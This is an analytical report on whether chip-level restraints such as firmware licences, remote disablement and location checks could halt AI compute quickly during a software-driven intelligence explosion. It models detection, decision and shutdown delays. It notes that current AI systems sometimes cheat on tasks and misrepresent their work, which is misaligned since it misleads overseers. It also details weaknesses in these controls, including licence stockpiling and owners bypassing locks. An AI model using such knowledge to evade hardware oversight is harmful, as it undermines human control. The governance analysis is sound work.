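# Could chip-level restraints act quickly enough against fast, software-driven AI progress?

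## What are chip-level restraints, and what is software-driven acceleration?

Chip-level restraints are controls in an AI chip or its firmware that can limit or stop the chip's work. Researchers have proposed them as a way to enforce rules on AI development, since advanced AI needs many specialised chips, which are hard to copy, unlike software. Software-driven acceleration is a speed-up in AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more or better chips. Whether the restraints could curb such a speed-up depends largely on timing.

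Suppose an AI developer owns a data centre with 100,000 chips. Its AI systems have taken over most of the research its staff used to do, and every week they find a way to get more capability out of the same chips. The developer buys no new hardware, so export officials have nothing to inspect. However, each chip runs only while it holds a valid digital licence issued by a public authority. The authority cannot send a stop signal, so it can only decline to renew the licences and wait for them to expire. If they have sixty days left, the systems will go through eight more weekly rounds of improvement before the chips stop, even if the authority noticed the trouble on the first day.

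No such licensing regime exists, but the developer's side of the case is closer to present practice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite self-reported figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%. Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off a runaway acceleration, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

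### Chips, training and software progress

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its basic functions. Manufacturers can often update it after sale, so a restraint that fits into firmware does not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

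Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier training run uses 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the resulting model can run on a cluster of only a few.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. It has been improving fast, but the exact rate is uncertain. The estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction in required computation per year. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would, a year from now, need about 33,000 at the low end of that range, or fewer than 1,700 at the high end, to get the same result in the same time.

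Human researchers, with growing help from AI, produced those gains. If AI systems took over the research altogether, the result could be a software-driven intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware, and years of progress fit into months or less. "Software" here covers training data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research staff, which then produces even better systems.

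This loop has a shorter delay than other routes to faster progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares it with loops that run through hardware. Putting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The software loop also has a delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months, but enhancing an existing model takes much less time. The weekly gains in the opening case would therefore have to come mainly from such enhancements and from better methods, not from a new model each week. Whether the loop would accelerate, or stall because of diminishing returns and a shortage of computation for experiments, is disputed.

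### Five kinds of restraint

The restraint in the opening case is an expiring licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline version, a signed digital permission that lets a chip do a set amount of work. After that, the chip halts or slows down unless it gets a new licence. The chip checks the signature against a key in its own memory, so it needs no network connection. The licence works as a dead man's switch, so an owner can't evade it by disconnecting the chip.

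With remote disablement, someone stops the chips by sending a command to them or to the data centre that runs them. The command has to get through, so an uncooperative owner could try to block it.

Usage metering counts what a chip does, such as its arithmetic operations or clock cycles. A meter alone does not stop a chip from running, but an offline licence depends on one to detect when the chip has used up its allowance.

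Location checks establish where a chip is. Servers at known sites send the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. A location check is a restraint only if the chip locks when it fails the check.

Limits on links between chips cap how much data a chip can exchange with others, or how many others it can reach at high speed. They are meant to allow small jobs while preventing an owner from joining thousands of chips into a training cluster.

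*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) is the most systematic source on how ready all these mechanisms are. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering effort but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear path to construction.

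| Restraint | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State of use, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | No AI licensing regime; Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative | No widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting to it over an export violation |
| Usage metering | Requires R&D | Nvidia's H100 has performance counters, but not tamper-resistant ones |
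| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term as outside limits on cluster size | Design only |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts, and Ansari allows that secret or proprietary work may be further along. The categories also overlap, since Ansari's "remote disablement" includes withholding a licence renewal, which this report groups with expiring licences. Still, the mechanisms that could stop a chip are the ones nobody has built to the standard that enforcement would need.

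Location checks have advanced since April. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, verifies which chips they have and where. This puts location checks into use, but only for monitoring. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and collects data in read-only form. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for failing the check. The tool's coverage is also modest. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024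 and 2025, more than four times the number Nvidia says its tool covers.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is also meant to find diverted chips, not to stop them. Congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The March 2026 text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* even counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so a regulator could carry out that version without putting anything on a chip.

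Authorities also have blunter ways to stop chips. A data-centre operator can switch its machines off, and cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts. Ansari rates account suspension as currently deployable, but it does not reach a developer that owns its chips. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that a bipartisan US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order throttling or a full shutdown of the most powerful AI models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill remains a proposal, and a company would still have to carry out any order itself. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Nvidia's Sentry quarantines individual AI agents that cross security boundaries, so although the press has also called it a "kill switch", it does not shut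 down a developer's chips.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. That may be too pessimistic for the simpler designs. O'Gara and colleagues think that some mechanisms could come through firmware or driver updates, using security features that chips already have. The Intel product also shows that chip licensing works commercially with willing customers, but not that it would hold against an owner with physical possession of the chip and a strong motive to break the licence.

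Manufacturers are still making chips without restraints, and those already in data centres will stay in operation for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also raises this difficulty. An authority could therefore stop only the covered chips, which are those that have a working restraint and are subject to the authority that issues licences. The opening case generously assumes that all 100,000 chips are covered.

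### Sales controls and running chips

Export controls apply when chips are sold, so they affect how many chips a developer can get but not how efficiently it uses the ones it has. Doubling the efficiency of its software has the same effect as doubling its number of chips. Rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation also weaken as software improves, because a model that once needed a run above the threshold can later be trained with a run below it. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments cannot withdraw a training method once people know it, although they could in principle recall a shipment of chips.

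Control over running chips seems more likely to last, because automated researchers can't run without chips, however good their ideas are. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing capacity could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

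A partial stop might slow AI research without halting it, though. One licence design that Ansari describes leaves an expired chip with 1% of its performance. For a workforce equivalent to a million researchers, 1% is ten thousand, and leading AI companies now employ researchers in the thousands. Those ten thousand would be badly short of computation for experiments, however, because the throttle would cut that by the same factor.

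Barnett's deeper worry is that models able to automate research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Controls would then have to cover small clusters as well as the giant ones used for training, which is much harder. I think controlling large stocks of chips would still help, because a few GPUs can run one copy of a model but not a million.

 The number of uncovered chips decides how much research survives a stop.

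Delay also matters because any methods the automated researchers find before the chips stop will remain afterwards, and each improvement lets people do more with chips that the restraints don't cover. A stop in the twelfth week would switch off the same machines as a stop in the second, but it would leave more efficient methods for anyone with chips of their own.

### Response latency

Response latency is the time from the start of a dangerous acceleration to the moment the chips stop. It has three parts:

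response latency = detection time + decision time + shutdown time

Detection time runs until the authority has evidence of the acceleration. Decision time runs from that evidence to the order to stop or the refusal to renew. Shutdown time runs from that decision until the chips halt, and with an offline licence it depends on how much use the licence still permits.

To use invented numbers for the opening case, if the authority needs three weeks to notice and one week to decide, and the licences then have 60 days left, the response latency is 21 + 7 + 60 = 88 days, or twelve complete weekly rounds of improvement. Halving the remaining licence time would save 30 days. If the chips stopped as soon as the authority decided, the latency would still be 28 days.

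Engineers already treat deciding when to restrain a chip and enforcing that restraint as separate problems. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulate a throttle inside the chip and leave detection to others, arguing that their mechanism can work with any trustworthy trigger. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates a slow online process that issues and renews licences from a fast one on the chip that enforces them, so faster enforcement would not shorten the licensing process.

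It is also uncertain when an acceleration starts. It may build up gradually inside a company, and Chan and colleagues want mandatory reporting partly because outsiders lack the data to recognise its onset. They also expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so delays in deciding how to respond would matter as much as delays in detection.

The times needed for detection, decision and shutdown must be measured separately because each depends on different evidence. Audits and company reports provide evidence about detection, the record of companies and governments about decision, and licence and chip designs about shutdown. The total must then be compared with an estimate of how far AI could improve in the same number of weeks.

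## How much could AI improve in weeks through software alone?

At today's pace, software progress makes little difference over a few weeks. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold a year and 3.5% a week. After four weeks, the 100,000 chips in the opening case would do the work of about 115,000. A few weeks' delay becomes dangerous only if automated research raises the pace many times over, so the risk depends on how far the pace could rise and how soon after automation.

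### The feedback loop and r

Suppose AI systems take over all the research at a developer whose stock of chips stays fixed. Let S be the efficiency of the developer's software, with S = 1 on the day of full automation. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research labour is proportional to S. The larger workforce finds improvements faster, but further improvements take more work as the easy ones run out.

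The returns to research effort, r, describe the balance between these two forces. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If R stands for cumulative input, with R = 1 at the start, then

S = R^r

Labour is proportional to S, so R grows at a rate kS for some constant k. Differentiating S = R^r gives dS/dt = rR^(r−1) × kS. Since R = S^(1/r), the term R^(r−1) equals S^(1−1/r). Dividing by S gives the growth rate of the software:

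g = g0 × S^(1−1/r)

Here g0 = rk is the growth rate at the start.

When r = 1, the exponent is zero and the software keeps growing at its original rate. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the workforce grows, so growth slows. At r = 0.5, every doubling of software halves the growth rate. Growth accelerates only when r is above 1. At r = 2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 41%.

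For r above 1, the growth rate after t years is

g = g0 / (1 − (1 − 1/r) × g0 × t)

With r = 1.5 and g0 = 1.8 a year (about sixfold yearly growth, since e^1.8 is roughly 6), the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 1.5 years, when the software is 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. Two months later the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinite growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model would stop matching reality before then, but it could still describe much of the rise.

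### A tenfold pace after about 17 months

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate from these that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

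Their supplementary material makes the equation above slightly more general by adding a parameter λ for the returns to having more researchers working at the same time. The exponent becomes λ(1 − 1/r), and the simple model sets λ to 1. Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and r of about 1.39, for an exponent of 0.39. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

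That value of λ is surprisingly high, because economists usually assume λ is at most 1 on the grounds that researchers duplicate each other's work. A value above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate at which they find improvements. With the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 21 months if λ = 1 and about three years if λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses in its own model.

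The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these include values below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation. Even within the range of central estimates, progress in the simple model takes three years to reach a tenfold pace at r = 1.2 but only about one year at r = 1.9.

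The starting rate matters too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates from several studies that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. At r = 1.5, starting from that rate would lengthen the year and a half to almost two years.

Chan and colleagues list other reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour, which could bias the result either way. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the estimate.

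The calculation cautiously assumes that progress starts at today's pace, even with millions of automated researchers at work. If those researchers sped up research immediately, progress in the first few weeks could be much faster.

### A jump at the start

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates software progress from the point when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour jumps 900-fold, but the stock of chips for experiments stays the same, so the pace of software progress rises much less, by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

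The evidence for that range is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up progress, and their answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure rose to 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median because less capable systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

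After the jump, r determines whether progress accelerates further. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubles it because better training makes each automated researcher more capable, and then adjusts it up and down several more times. The final median is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The model also caps software efficiency at between a million and ten quadrillion times its starting level, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that cap. Forethought runs the simulation many times, drawing parameters at random from these ranges, and counts the outcomes.

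| Amount of AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of overall progress, and Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computation. Software alone would therefore have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress. For comparison, getting from GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, to ChatGPT took three years. The odds apply only if full automation happens and nobody pauses to check the results. Forethought has little faith in the exact numbers and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

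In the first weeks, the size of the jump matters much more than r. At Forethought's median values, each doubling of software raises the pace by only 3.5%, so the first month is almost as fast as the months that follow. Chan and colleagues instead describe an ordinary first month and a very fast one more than a year later.

A sudden jump may be unrealistic, because companies already automate their research piece by piece. Forethought also ran a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rose from 17% to 32%, but Forethought attributes the increase to the more aggressive parameters it used in that version.

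*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, projects faster progress than most of these simulations. Its forecasters rely less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. By Forethought's account, they expect a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that matches the best human researchers. At the higher speed, a year of software progress at today's pace would take less than a day. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median scenario. The 417-fold figure is an untested judgement about systems that do not exist.

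### Experiments need chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues leave this need out of their equation. Forethought includes it, but in a form that lets extra labour make up for missing chips without any firm limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computation. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards computation, one can probably replace the other easily. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that response. With a fixed stock of chips, a growing automated workforce can keep raising the research effort if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

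Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour and chips can substitute for each other depends on how they measure computing. With the raw amount of computation, they get an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means substitution is easy. The estimate becomes indistinguishable from zero when they instead count experiments close in size to the leading models, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The two measures differ because leading models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper.

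Neither result is strong. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation for most of them, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption is a particular problem for the result near zero, because it fixes the number of frontier-size experiments in advance.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers the economic argument that limited computation would hold back software progress. If labour and computation have equal weight, an unlimited supply of labour could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. An estimate for US manufacturing, σ = 0.7, gives a limit of about sixfold. Forethought considers any limit below tenfold implausible, because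 a vast supply of skilled labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the process. It thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the limit at 32-fold or higher.

Its best argument concerns the size of experiments. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. Progress might continue even if only experiments near the size of the leading models count and their number stays fixed. Over the past ten years, the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic result, but it is not conclusive, because the computation available for smaller experiments was growing all that time and would not grow in a software-driven explosion.

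Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. For a period of weeks, the change in the pace of progress is a more useful measure. In the same formula, a 1,000-fold rise in research labour increases the pace about thirtyfold at ρ = 0, tenfold at ρ = −0.2 and fivefold at ρ = −0.4, where a lower ρ means that labour substitutes less easily for computing power. A shortage of chips would reduce the jump without preventing it, unless experiments are as strict a limit as Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of substitutability suggests.

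### Gains that need scale, people or data

Fixed hardware could also slow progress by preventing improvements that appear only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of initial training improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

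The available estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. Forethought multiplies its own r by 9/16 for this reason. That adjustment alone would lower an r of 1.5 to 0.84, and progress would slow after full automation instead of accelerating, though other adjustments would raise r.

Research tasks that AI does badly could slow the rest of the research. Cunningham and colleagues show how this leads to a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency would only double even if that process needed no computation at all. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. The researchers expect AI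 to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects that the simple equation combines. Better technology lets a given amount of computation do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement each other, so plentiful AI labour on some can't fully offset slow work on others. More copies of the same AI may therefore achieve much less than AI that can take over the remaining human tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

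Data is a weaker constraint on AI research than on most other fields. Chan and colleagues note that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. But models already learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and AI research offers similar feedback. Improvement in biology may have to wait for slower, more expensive experiments. Progress could therefore be very fast in the skills needed for AI research and much slower elsewhere, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration.

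### Training runs and generation time

In the simple equation, progress is continuous, so each improvement immediately helps to find the next. In practice, many improvements help only after developers have trained a new model, which takes about three months.

Ord uses "generation time" for the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. It might be months for better initial training and seconds for better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. He proves that capability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they fall from a year to six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they fall from a year to a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time.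 The same is true if there is a minimum generation time, no matter how much each generation improves.

Ord thinks a minimum is likely. Progress would then accelerate as AI replaces slow human steps, settle at a high but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. This makes the simple model's infinite growth less believable, but progress could still be fast. Ord points out that research running steadily at ten times its old pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

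Generation time is a much tighter limit over a few weeks, because no new model arrives within four weeks unless its training run was already under way. Developers can still improve existing models, and they can use efficiency gains to shorten the next run. When Forethought tested a requirement that training time halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled, its odds hardly changed. However, that test assumes that training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts.

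A study that Forethought cites found that a single technique applied after a model's main training often improved it in a particular domain as much as five times more training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times more would. Ord expects the shortest improvement loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else about the model changes. The first few weeks could therefore bring a burst of gains, which would probably level off until a new model was ready.

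### What researchers had measured by late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, training computation or any other outside input. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

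They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability. With these values, a one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop falls short, although they see evidence that it is getting stronger.

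The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty. If the return to research (r) were 1.7, which is within the range Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to 9% and the loop would already meet it. This comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues count spending on computation as well as labour. The threshold would rise if r were below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is below 1 unless algorithmic progress has sped up just as much.

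The data on productivity are also weak. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model, and an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day. All these figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, which is one of the figures most needed to test their condition.

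Even a better measurement would not give a clear warning. Ord shows that whether growth will explode depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A loop below the threshold in September 2026 is evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but it is little help in predicting when it might.

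### When a few weeks would matter

The table shows how much more efficient software would become at different speeds, starting from sixfold growth a year and holding each pace constant.

| Pace compared with today | Where it appears in the estimates | Gain in 4 weeks | Gain in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | Today | 1.15-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 times | Forethought's smallest jump at full automation | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
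| 8 times | Forethought's median jump | 3-fold | 28-fold |
| 10 times | Chan and colleagues, about 17 months after full automation | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 32 times | Forethought's largest jump | 84-fold | About 600,000-fold |

Training times and the need for experiments would almost certainly slow progress before it reached the 600,000-fold gain in the last row, which would bring software close to Forethought's lowest ceiling. The 12-week gains at eight and ten times today's pace would also require ways around a three-month training run. The four-week figures are more credible, because improvements to existing models could supply much of the gain.

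Even the smaller speedups would matter. If software improved ten times as fast as it does today, the 100,000 chips in the opening case would do the work of 400,000 after four weeks. If it improved only twice as fast, AI progress would continue at its recent rate without new hardware, given Forethought's assumption that software and hardware each supply half of that progress.

Large gains within weeks therefore require AI to have taken over all or nearly all of the research. If Chan and colleagues are right about the path, that point comes more than a year before the pace reaches tenfold, and a slow response in the first months would do little harm. If full automation brings a jump like Forethought's median estimate, even the first month matters. The evidence is consistent with both paths, and with a third in which progress never becomes fast enough for a few weeks to make much difference,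 because r is below 1 or experiments run short.

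## How soon would chips stop once permission to run is withdrawn?

An authority can stop a developer's chips by ordering the operator to switch them off or by refusing to renew their licences. An order can take effect within minutes, but it may never work if the operator disobeys. Refusing renewal is slower but doesn't require the operator's cooperation. The chips can keep running until the licences they already hold run out, so the delay depends on how long each licence lasts and how many the authority issued in advance.

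### A licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence system that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that specifies its serial number, which chip it is for, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that chip may run. The licensing authority signs the file so that the chip can detect a forged or altered licence.

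The system works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it verifies its own firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature and compares the device ID in the licence with its own. It also checks that the licence ID is higher than that of any licence it has already used, and that the allowance is a sensible number.
3. If the licence passes, the chip makes a permanent record of the licence ID and adds the allowance to a meter.
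4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until it gets one.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence ID prevents an owner from using it twice on the same chip.

Petrie counts clock cycles because they follow running time closely and every AI chip can already count them. Counting arithmetic operations would give more information about what the chip is doing, but this design only needs to switch chips on or off.

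The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. Petrie doesn't give a clock speed. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence would last

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

An owner who halved the clock speed would make the licence last 13.6 days, but the chip would do no more total work. The licence therefore limits how much computing the chip can do more strictly than how long it can run.

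Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Such licences still need research and development, so the 6.8-day figure is for a proposed design.

### From refusal to halt

When the authority stops issuing licences, a chip that has just loaded a new one can run for almost 6.8 more days, while a chip whose licence is about to expire stops almost immediately. If the developer's chips renew at evenly spread times, their remaining times are spread evenly from zero to 6.8 days and average 3.4 days. For any licence period P, the average delay is then P/2 and the longest is P.

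The chips would stop one after another, with a quarter off after 1.7 days and half after 3.4. In the opening case, the 100,000 chips would still do 340,000 chip-days of work after the refusal, as much as the whole data centre does in 3.4 days. A large training run would be disrupted early, because the developer would have to regroup the remaining chips each time more of them stopped. Automated researchers that each need only a few chips could carry on until their own chips stopped.

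If all the chips renewed their permission at the same moment each week, they would all stop together. An authority that decided to withdraw permission just after a renewal would wait nearly a week for any chip to stop. Staggered renewals make the delay more predictable and stop some chips soon after the decision.

### Stored licences

These figures assume that a chip holds only the licence it is using. Petrie suggests letting chips store several, so that a late delivery does not interrupt legitimate work. Each spare licence adds one licence period, P, to the delay, so s spares give an average delay of (s + ½)P and a maximum of (s + 1)P. With one spare, chips on 6.8-day licences would run for 6.8 to 13.6 days after a refusal, averaging 10.2. With four spares, the average would be about 31 days and the maximum 34.

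An owner who expects to be refused new licences has good reason to stockpile them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes device attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report on its state. The authority would issue new licences only after this report showed that the chip had used its old ones.

Applied with complete strictness, this rule would leave chips idle between licences, so the authority would probably issue each licence a little early. If it did so one day before the old licence ran out, a chip would have between 1 and 7.8 days left when the authority refused a new one. The average would be 4.4 days, only a day more than with no overlap. Strict accounting for stored licences therefore saves far more time than a modest overlap adds.

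How soon chips stop also depends on who holds the unused licences. In Petrie's scheme the authority creates them, but the chipmaker may distribute them from its existing servers. The chipmaker could withhold any licence still on those servers as soon as it learned that permission had been withdrawn. Nobody could recall a licence that the owner had already downloaded, because an offline chip checks only the licence file and its own records.

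Automatic renewal creates a smaller delay. An authority that handles hundreds of thousands of chips would want software to approve routine requests, and someone would have to change the software's settings before a refusal took effect. This should be quick if the authority has prepared for it. But if the authority forgot to tell a distributor, every chip that renewed in the meantime would have permission to run for another full period.

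### Memory that a chip can write only once

A chip must keep a record of the licences it has used that survives power loss and that its owner cannot erase. Ordinary flash memory is usually too easy to rewrite. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny fuses inside the chip that each store one bit and cannot be reset. Chips with rollback protection already use this kind of one-way counter to reject outdated firmware.

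But every licence would use up at least one bit, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has to work for five years, each licence must last about 18 days with 100 spare bits, or about six months with 10. After a refusal, the chip would keep running for an average of nine days in the first case and three months in the second. The 60-day licences in the opening case would need about 30 bits.

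Restarts make the shortage worse because, in this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Each restart therefore uses another licence and another bit. If a chip restarted once a month for five years, two licences a month would use 120 bits. A chip with only 100 bits would need licences that lasted the whole month, rather than 18 days.

The number of free bits is unclear. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip has the security features the licence system needs, but Petrie notes that the documentation does not show how much secure memory remains. The figures of 18 days and six months are therefore examples of how the limit works, not estimates for a particular chip.

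Petrie also describes a version that avoids this limit. The chip generates a request containing fresh random data, and the authority signs a reply that is valid only for that request. Old replies don't work for new requests, so the chip no longer needs a permanent list of used licences, and the authority could make licences as short as it liked. But every chip would need a way to send a request and receive a reply each time it started up or its licence ran out, even in a data centre with no outside network connection.

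### Thousands of locks in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this exchange into the chip's circuits. The design spreads thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

To get permission, a block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip passes it to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with every operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

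A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Using so many improves security, because an owner would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, whereas a firmware lock may have a single weak point. In either design, a chip whose owner got past the lock would keep running after permission was withdrawn.

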